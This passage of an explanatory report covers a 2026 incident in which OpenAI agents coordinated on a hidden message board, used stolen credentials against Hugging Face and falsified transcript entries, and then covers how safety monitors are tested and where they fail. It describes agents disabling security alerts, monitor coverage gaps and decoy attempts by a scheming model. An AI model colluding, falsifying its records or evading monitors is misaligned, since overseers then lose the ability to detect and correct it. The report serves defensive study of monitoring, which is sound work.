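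This wasn't always entirely selfless. Many volunteers had already seen a flag they weren't supposed to have, and believed the imaginary scorer would fail them whatever they did. But agents also shared discoveries that could no longer help them, and the investigators didn't notice any that tried to use the others' work without contributing.

OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes they generalised this habit to channels it had not provided. During training, agents sometimes improvised channels even when the tool was switched off, and the training reinforced this. In one of the training runs behind the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data that agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply. According to SC Media (2026), OpenAI's Eric Wallace said at the Black Hat security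 conference that agents with different tasks had reasoned that helping the group could save everyone time.

The analysis agents also tagged the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or other agents' records | 89 |
| Gaining shared resources or credentials | 66 |
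| Carrying out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these tags carefully. If they are roughly right, most of these agents joined because the attack seemed useful for a problem they shared, and only a quarter did so partly because it was their job. A monitor that looked only for one agent ordering another to act would therefore miss much of why agents joined.

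### The agents that objected

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that refused to take part at all, after concluding that another agent was doing something malicious. A second agent chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using the stolen credentials.

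In another case, an agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the other agents on the board for consent. One of them vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent complied. The agent that objected had found the Hugging Face credentials and made the first breakthrough in the attack. Anyone labelling these transcripts would have to judge each action separately, because an agent's objection to one action is not evidence that its other actions were innocent.

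The search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone. A few raised their concerns on the board instead, treating it as the proper authority.

It is hard to work out what made the other agents join, because fewer than 54 of the 533 established agents saw the same messages and stayed out. Some of those may have been busy with their own tasks. Tens of thousands of other agents never used the board, but they make a poor comparison because the board attracted mainly agents with impossible tasks. A search that compared them with the board's users might find little more than the signs of a hard task.

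### Readable messages that nobody was reading

These agents made little effort to hide their coordination from people. They wrote in abbreviated but recognisable English, and many commented on the board in their reasoning. OpenAI also had several chances to notice before the attack on Hugging Face:

- On 12 May, an agent whose training task depended on a missing file left a note asking others to upload it. Agents began finding such notes the next day and adding their own.
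- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the resulting message board, and also saw agents reaching parts of the internet that OpenAI had closed to them.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic made the server unavailable. OpenAI then found that agents had taken control of it, and rebuilt it.

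OpenAI says that even after the rebuild, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand the significance of the messages. The internal model that later led the attack was in training while agents used the earlier board.

The warning sign was that agents supposed to be isolated were communicating at all. Their first notes were easy to dismiss, since a request for a missing file is hardly alarming. A developer can detect such communication without interpreting the messages, by looking for text that one agent writes and another reads. OpenAI now plans to include unauthorised coordination among the behaviours that trigger an escalation, and has replayed the incident through its newer monitors.

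Understanding what the agents were planning would have been harder. The founder's first message was little more than a task name and a request for ideas, yet other agents seemed to understand such messages immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents shared a lot of context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. The investigators often couldn't interpret a message until they had found its author and read the surrounding reasoning. Developers therefore need to record who wrote and read each message, as well as the message itself.

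The incident is weak evidence about how easily a developer could find a signal that agents were trying to hide, because these agents worried a great deal about an automated scorer and very little about human readers. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last.

### Falsified transcripts

Because the agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, they tried hard to change them. The investigators found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which some recorded commands or results were false. In one, a command that should have printed REAL appears to have printed SPOOFTEST. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests like this one. Many agents also wanted to remove earlier evidence from their transcripts, but the investigators found none that had succeeded by 13 July.

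The true number is probably higher. An earlier search for deception hadn't picked up the falsified results, and even the search designed to find them missed some, including one by the board's founder. More thorough falsification would also be harder to spot.

OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. But the transcripts it gave the investigators did contain false results. Both can be true only if the graders and monitors use a different record, or if OpenAI had not observed the cases that the investigators found. A developer in this position needs to know which record its monitors read.

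False entries are especially dangerous in training data. If a transcript shows a harmless command where the agent actually ran a harmful one, a developer may label the step innocent and teach its monitor to ignore the surrounding activity. A replay that starts after the false entry would also give the model a false history. The wrong labels in METR's MALT collection are accidental, but an agent that falsifies its record can choose what to hide, so the errors could be concentrated in the behaviour the monitor most needs to learn to recognise.

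A search found no attempts by the agents to manipulate their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. The investigators think this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on models' reasoning, so the agents had not learned to adjust it for a reader. Reasoning that doesn't match the recorded results is therefore a useful warning, and the developer can leave out any steps it cannot confirm from other logs.

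### Gaps in the evidence

The investigators estimate that their transcripts cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. Some of the rest disappeared when the agents' computing environments reset. Agents also exchanged messages elsewhere, including through outside services, but these were probably only a small share of the total.

OpenAI set the dates and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The investigation therefore left out how the behaviour had developed in training and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they note in the text. They also acknowledge that worry about discouraging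 companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions.

A more serious gap for studying coordination is that nobody investigating could run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and encrypted its weights. Even OpenAI's own researchers had no access. They could not remove a message from an agent's history, run the agent again and see whether it still joined the attack. Explanations of why agents joined therefore rest on what the agents wrote in their reasoning and on the order of events. OpenAI has kept the weights in restricted storage, so it could still run this test. Outsiders would have trouble recreating the conditions with another model because OpenAI's report leaves out the prompt it gave the agents, as Forlini points out.

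### Could the AI readers be trusted?

GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice of reader because it had taken part in the attack and because, in June, METR (2026) had reported catching it cheating more often than any other public model tested in the same setup. Its analysis agents also made obvious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

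The analysis agent also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. One agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made the code sound harmless. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound *too* worrying, since the other agents on the board had approved it.

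Critics of the investigation objected strongly to this use of a model involved in the attack. One said the method would fail catastrophically if the models were scheming together. Others asked whether the investigators could have used another company's model, or an open one whose internal activity they could have examined.

Wijk and colleagues had already conceded much of this in their report. They had not noticed GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have, and they thought that reading about so much collusion might have encouraged the model to collude. They defended using it on the grounds that people could not have read that much material in the time available. They do not say whether they could have used a model from another company.

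Some of the findings depend much more on the AI readers than others do. Anyone with the data could check the size of the board and the wording of its messages. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is more doubtful, because an AI reader that makes excuses for the agents would tend to miss such attempts. OpenAI's own search for severe deception had found nothing notable by then, but it was unfinished.

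## How can a retrained monitor be tested, and what did OpenAI's replay show?

One way to test an improved monitor is to run it on the record of an attack that went unnoticed at the time. OpenAI did this with the July attack on Hugging Face, using a monitoring system it had greatly expanded since the attack. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes the system and how the company tests it.

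### OpenAI's system

The system starts with cheap checks and spends more computing power on whatever they flag. Two news outlets that covered the post in detail, Diario TI and NDTV Profit, describe four layers:

- *Probes* look for worrying patterns in the policy model's activations. OpenAI tuned them to catch as much as possible, at the cost of more false alarms.
- *A reviewer model* reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, with the same context that the agent had when it acted.
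- *Investigating agents* reconstruct a flagged case. They can read the agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment. One looks for incidents that need somebody to step in, and another for behaviour that is worth studying.
- *A further automated investigation*, for sensitive work, compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

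OpenAI is still finding out whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. For training runs of its most advanced models and internal use of Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI skips the probes and sends activity straight to the reviewer.

OpenAI's new safety monitoring system covers every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and all internal Codex traffic, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The Next Web reports that the monitoring uses an extra 20% of computing power.

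Urgent alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical ones pause the work automatically. But false alarms limit what OpenAI can ask of its staff. Diario TI reports that only alerts about frontier training can wake staff at night. Alerts about other work go out during office hours, and OpenAI has turned off alerts for internal Codex traffic. The company is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

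### The replay

OpenAI replayed the behaviour recorded in July through its current monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped from their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given its responders time to interrupt the attack. Nobody outside the company has published a check of this result.

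The replay result supports monitoring in general, but it isn't evidence that the monitors got better. The attack began in cybersecurity tests on which OpenAI ran no misalignment monitors, so the replay compares a monitor with no monitor. OpenAI had already argued in its August technical report that its production safeguards would have recognised the incident as unsafe. If so, much of the benefit came from switching monitoring on. To measure what any retraining had added, OpenAI would need to run the same record through its old and new monitors, with their thresholds set to produce the same number of false alarms.

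False alarms matter because a monitor that raises alarms constantly will also raise one soon after an escape. A more demanding replay would mix the July transcripts into ordinary traffic from the same week and count the innocent transcripts that the monitors ranked as equally urgent, since the security team would have had to deal with those too.

The agents in a recording also can't react to being watched. Agents that knew about the new monitors might have been more careful than those in July, and the replay can't show how well the monitors would work against such agents.

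The replay also doesn't test what people would have done with the alert. When an alarm led responders to the agents' message board in late June, they left the board running. Under the current rules, an alert about an evaluation goes out only during office hours, so how long responders had to act would depend on when it arrived. OpenAI measured the 30 minutes from the escape, but a developer worried about collusion would want to know how soon the monitors reported the message board, which agents were using before they attacked anyone outside the company.

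### The September case

In September, a model in a live training run found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment. The Tribune reports that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October.

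This is better evidence than the replay because the monitors had to recognise an escape as it happened, and real people had to respond. However, OpenAI could describe this case because its monitors had caught it. If another model had escaped unnoticed that month, the post could not have included it.

Two successes would be a small sample even if both had been fair tests. A monitor that catches only 22% of incidents would catch two in a row about 5% of the time (0.22 × 0.22), so two catches barely rule out a monitor that bad. For a developer to be equally confident that a monitor catches at least 95% of incidents, it would need to catch all 59 in a test of 59 unrelated incidents.

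### Did the incident train the monitors or only test them?

OpenAI says its monitor tests included recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and Diario TI also lists synthetic transcripts. It is not established whether OpenAI also used the incidents to build the monitors. If it did, the replay is much weaker evidence.

An incident can influence a monitor without appearing in its training set. An engineer might write two versions of the reviewer's instructions, try both on the July transcripts and keep the one that does better. A later replay of the July attack would then partly measure how well the instructions fit those transcripts. OpenAI found that monitors running on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more than those on two sibling models, Terra and Luna, but acknowledged that this was partly because it had optimised the instructions for Sol. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's post gives no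 detection rates.

The last layer creates a more direct problem because its evidence, according to NDTV Profit, includes information from previous incidents. This can help in daily use, since a new attack may resemble an old one. But in a replay of the July incident, an investigator with access to the July reports could recognise the attack by looking it up. OpenAI would need to remove everything about the incident from that layer before the test.

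Even with all of this under control, OpenAI's engineers knew that the attack had begun in an unmonitored evaluation when they extended monitoring to more evaluations. Not extending it would have been negligent, but the wider coverage made the replay likely to succeed whatever else they changed.

### What the outside reviewers found

Two outside researchers, David Rein of METR and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, looked for ways OpenAI's monitoring could fail, rather than starting from a past incident as a replay does. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) summarises their three-week exercise, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. They had access to OpenAI's internal code, the monitors' instructions and settings, and about a dozen of the staff who worked on the monitors. They mainly wanted to know how much of the agents' work OpenAI monitored, and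 whether an agent could in principle disable or subvert the monitoring. They assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, before most of the expansion.

The reviewers looked at the work that GPT-5.5 and stronger models did as agents inside OpenAI, and estimated that the monitoring could have covered only about 75–94% of it, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. Diario TI reports that between May and July the monitor may also have missed about 10% of the Codex traffic it was meant to cover, because it did not check the points at which an agent's earlier work was condensed into a summary. The monitor reviewed an agent's work only after the agent finished its turn, so an agent could go unreviewed for as long as it kept working.

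Gaps like these limit what retraining can achieve. If a monitor catches 90% of the misbehaviour it reads but reads only 75–94% of the traffic, it catches 68–85% overall, assuming that misbehaviour is spread evenly. An agent that knew where the gaps were could concentrate its misbehaviour there, which would lower the overall figure further.

The reviewers found other weaknesses that an agent could have exploited deliberately. One could have kept hundreds of an agent's recent actions from being monitored, and two settings could switch off monitoring for new agents. Another weakness could make the monitor malfunction so that no case reached a human reviewer. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that Codex agents may have had a way to bypass their security limits and act with their users' full permissions.

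None of these problems would appear in a replay, because the person running it gives the transcript directly to the monitor, whereas in real use the transcript has to reach the monitor before it can be checked.

The reviewers recommended that OpenAI check agents at regular intervals instead of only at the end of a task, confirm that the monitoring is running, look for new weaknesses periodically, and better separate the agents from the system that watches them. The system described in October follows some of this advice. For Codex and frontier training, the reviewer model now also reads an agent's work whenever the agent summarises it, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

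OpenAI now says that it has fixed most of the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards and is still working on one, but the reviewers have not verified the fixes. METR's summary first reported, on OpenAI's word, that the company had patched all of them, and METR amended this on 29 October. The public knows only the outline of the reviewers' findings. OpenAI received a 61-page report and had the right to remove sensitive information from the published summary.

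### Agents that weakened the monitoring

In October, OpenAI confirmed that agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had disabled monitoring meant to detect their own unexpected behaviour. In one case, on 3 October, a user had told a GPT-6.1 Sol agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include automated security notifications and turned them off. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) reports that neither run was stopped automatically and that OpenAI later revised one of its review checks.

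The Slack case looks more like an overzealous reading of an instruction than an attempt to escape oversight, so it would probably not count as a caught attempt in Greenblatt and Shlegeris's sense. The effect on the monitoring is the same whatever the agent's motive. It also distorts later tests, because an agent that switches off its monitor may remove its own behaviour from the cases the developer uses to test the next monitor.

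The developer can guard against this by having someone investigate whenever an agent is running but no monitoring records arrive. The developer can also send a known example of misbehaviour through the whole system every few hours and check that the right person receives an alert. This is a weak test of how well the monitor spots misbehaviour, but it would reveal a broken connection or a changed setting that a test on stored transcripts would miss.

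### Turning failures into standing tests

When OpenAI identifies a new way a model fails, it often builds a fixed set of tasks that might provoke the same failure and runs later models on them. In a post of 3 December 2026, OpenAI listed the kinds of failure these tests cover for its GPT-6.2 models, including getting around restrictions, misleading users about obstacles, and taking destructive actions or exceeding permissions. One set tests for unauthorised coordination, meaning whether an agent carries out unauthorised requests from other agents. Much of what happened on the July message board was coordination of this kind.

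These tests measure the policy model's behaviour, and a model that passes them produces no misbehaviour for a monitor to catch. But when the developer's latest model fails one, the developer gets a new on-policy transcript, made under known conditions, and can run its monitor on it. A standing test can therefore supply new material for the monitor long after everyone has become familiar with the original incident.

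Models may notice that the tests are artificial. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what an evaluation is looking for, and was surprised that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. The tests are therefore more useful for comparing two models than for predicting how often either will misbehave, and a monitor's catch rate on transcripts from these tests calls for the same caution.

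To make its tests more realistic, OpenAI also takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has different models continue from the same point. For agents, another language model simulates tool responses, using the original records and a copy of the code the agent was working on. A developer could use this method to put a new model in the same situation as an old incident and test the monitor on its behaviour. As in AISI's replays, though, the new model may detect that the responses are simulated.

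### Why caught cases make a monitor look good

A monitor can do very well on caught cases and still miss a large share of the misbehaviour. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts in a year. It writes something incriminating in its reasoning in 60 of them, and the existing monitors catch only those 60. The developer trains a new monitor on 45 of the caught attempts and keeps the other 15 for testing. The new monitor catches all 15, for a score of 100%. If it also catches 4 of the 40 attempts that the existing monitors missed, its real catch rate is 64%.

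The developer in this example correctly kept the 15 test cases separate from the training cases, but all 60 were cases that a monitor could already catch. Adding more such cases would make the score of 100% look more reliable without making it more accurate.

The July attacks on Hugging Face and on AISI's chosen target partly avoid this problem because no misalignment monitor found them, so they are better test material than anything a monitor flagged. But they were discovered because they affected outsiders and left obvious traces. If an agent had quietly weakened a piece of research, there would have been no victim to lock it out and no strange network traffic to trigger an alarm.

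A retrained monitor can also do well on the kind of misbehaviour that was caught but poorly on other kinds, as Rivera and colleagues found when they corrected colluding monitors.

### How much are 300 variants worth?

A developer can generate hundreds of variants from one caught attempt, but a catch rate measured on 300 of them is less precise than it looks. The variants share a setting, a goal and much of their wording, so a monitor that recognises one will probably recognise most of the rest.

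Statisticians describe this with a correlation, which is 0 if catching one variant makes it no more likely that the monitor will catch another, and 1 if it always catches all the variants of an incident or none. For *n* variants with correlation *r*, the number of unrelated examples that would be equally informative is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With 300 variants and a correlation of 0.5, this is 300 / (1 + 299 × 0.5), or 300 / 150.5, which is about 2. Making more variants hardly helps. However many the developer adds, the result never rises above 1 / *r*, which is 2 in this case. More incidents help a great deal, as the table shows:

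| Test set | Correlation within an incident | Equivalent number of unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|
| 300 variants of one incident | 0.5 | 2 |
| 300 variants of one incident | 0.1 | 10 |
| 10 variants of each of 30 incidents | 0.5 | 55 |
| 300 separate incidents | n/a | 300 |

Suppose the monitor catches 270 of the 300 examples, or 90%. If the examples were unrelated, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) would be about 1.7 percentage points. With only two examples' worth of information, it is about 21 points, and the developer has learned almost nothing about how the monitor will do on the next incident.

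The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. To estimate it, a developer needs several incidents, so that they can see whether the monitor tends to catch or miss all the variants of each one together. With a single incident, the developer can still use the 300 variants to find out which details the monitor relies on. If renaming a file makes the monitor miss the attack, the developer has found a weakness that the original transcript would not have revealed.

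### Decoys

Greenblatt and Shlegeris's worry that a schemer might stage clumsy attempts applies to testing as well as training, because each staged attempt the monitor catches improves its record. If a model makes 18 clumsy attempts and 2 careful ones, and the monitor catches only the clumsy ones, the monitor's catch rate is 90%. That might reassure everyone, although the monitor missed the only two attempts the model meant to succeed. The developer might also retrain the monitor on the 18 it caught, making it more specialised in catching clumsy attempts.

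This danger is hypothetical. Decoys only make sense for a model that has long-term plans and some idea of how its overseers will respond. Still, a developer can take some simple precautions. It can estimate how much harm each caught attempt would have done if nobody had intervened, and report the catch rate separately for attempts that could have succeeded. It can also let the model continue the attempt in a simulation, since a decoy may turn out to achieve nothing. And it can keep using a red team, as Greenblatt and Shlegeris advise.

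### When the next model behaves differently

A monitor that recognises one model's misbehaviour may miss the same misbehaviour by its successor. Most of the agents in the July attack ran on an internal model that OpenAI has since deactivated, so the replay tested the current monitors mostly on that model's behaviour. OpenAI says that more advanced models, including Astra, have more control over what their reasoning reveals. A monitor that relied on the open planning in the July transcripts could do worse on a model that planned less openly.

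Probes have a different problem, because a new model's activations may be arranged differently. The developer can collect new activations by running the old transcripts through the new model, but that text is off-policy, so the new model is processing a record of an attack rather than carrying one out.

OpenAI tries not to teach its models to evade the monitors. According to NDTV Profit, when a training example triggers a monitor, the company keeps the example in the training data and leaves its reward unchanged. The drawback is that a model still gets any reward it earned while misbehaving. Some pressure to evade the monitors also remains, because OpenAI tracks flags during training and uses them to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run.

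### Estimating what nobody caught

A developer with two monitors can use ecologists' method of counting animals to estimate how many cases both monitors have missed. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If half of the next catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the population.

Suppose two monitors read the same traffic and people confirm each flagged case. One monitor finds 20 cases and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The first monitor has found 10 of the second's 15 cases, or two-thirds. If the monitors' successes are independent, the first has also found about two-thirds of *all* the cases, so there are about 30 in total. Together the monitors have found 25 cases (20 + 15 − 10), which leaves about 5 that neither has found.

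The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. With 8 cases in common instead of 10, the total would be about 38, and the number unseen would rise from 5 to about 11. The estimate also assumes that the two monitors catch cases independently, which is unlikely. If there were 40 more cases of a kind that neither monitor could detect, the counts would still be 20, 15 and 10, and the estimate would still be 30. Shared blind spots make the estimate too low, so a developer should treat the 5 unseen cases as close to a minimum. Monitors that specialise in different kinds of misbehaviour overlap less, which can make the estimate too high.

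Monitors are likely to share blind spots if they are built from similar models, as Wong and colleagues' judges were, or trained on the same incidents. A developer would do better to compare methods that use different evidence, such as a probe that reads activations and an investigator that works from network logs.

OpenAI's layers can't provide this comparison in their normal arrangement, because each one mostly receives what the previous layer passed on, and a reviewer can't find a case that never reaches it. OpenAI could instead run the probes and the reviewer separately on the same random sample of traffic and compare the results only after both have finished.

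People outside OpenAI can also find cases that its monitors miss. The Next Web describes accounts on a public wiki that shared ways around restrictions and set up backup pages when moderators began removing their content. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, and much of the traffic came from the cloud platform that OpenAI uses. Anyone can pick such a name or rent such a server, so the attribution is circumstantial. If the accounts were OpenAI's agents, its monitoring missed publicly visible coordination.

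### Random audits

Random sampling is the most direct way to look for cases that a monitor missed, because the choice of what to review doesn't depend on the monitor. OpenAI's 5% sample does this for the probes. Out of a million transcripts that the probes pass, the reviewer would read 50,000. If it found 3 real cases, the developer could estimate that the probes had missed about 60 (3 × 20). If it found none, the developer could be about 95% confident that the probes had missed fewer than 60 cases of the kinds that the reviewer would recognise.

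That last condition matters because a reviewer that accepts a model's excuses, as Anthropic's new monitors did with Mythos 5, will approve a bad transcript whether it came from a probe or a random draw. People therefore need to review some of the sample. OpenAI lists audits of its current internal traffic among its tests.

People can't read 50,000 long transcripts, and if 10 in a million were bad, they would have to read 100,000 on average to find one. The developer can make better use of reviewers' time by sampling some work more heavily, for example one in 10 transcripts from agents with access to sensitive systems and one in 1,000 from the rest. Each bad transcript found would then count as about 10 or 1,000, depending on its group, so the developer could still estimate the total. Sampling extra transcripts that scored just below the monitor's threshold would show whether the threshold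 was too high.

A small random sample is poor protection against a single catastrophic act, because a 5% sample has a 95% chance of missing it. Sampling works better against repeated misbehaviour. If an agent misbehaves in 45 transcripts, a 5% sample has about a 90% chance of including at least one of them.

### Whole incidents and later ones

A developer with five incidents can train a monitor on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat this until every incident has been used as the test. The worst of the five results is more informative than the average, because the next incident may differ from these five as much as the worst-scoring one differed from the other four. The developer should redo every choice in each round, including the monitor's instructions and its threshold, so that the test incident hasn't influenced any of them.

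Later incidents provide a cleaner test, because nobody could have fitted the monitor to them. The developer records the monitor's exact version and threshold, then runs that version on every incident discovered afterwards, however it was found. Cases reported by victims, users or outside researchers matter most, because they weren't selected using the monitor. If the developer had frozen a monitor after July, the September escape and the October agents that weakened their monitoring would be suitable tests.

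Once the developer retrains the monitor on those cases, the developer can no longer use them to test how it handles new attacks. They can still be used to check that later versions haven't become worse at catching old attacks, but the developer has to wait for another incident to learn more about how the monitor handles new ones.

OpenAI can avoid some of the waiting by giving AI auditors a lot of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. The auditors can change the task, watch the response and try again. OpenAI reports that they have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user. The company also uses these cases to test whether its safeguards would detect the behaviour. A developer could reserve some of these cases for testing monitors that have never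 seen anything similar. But the auditors can find only the kinds of misbehaviour they search for, and an auditor built on the same model as the monitor may overlook the same things.
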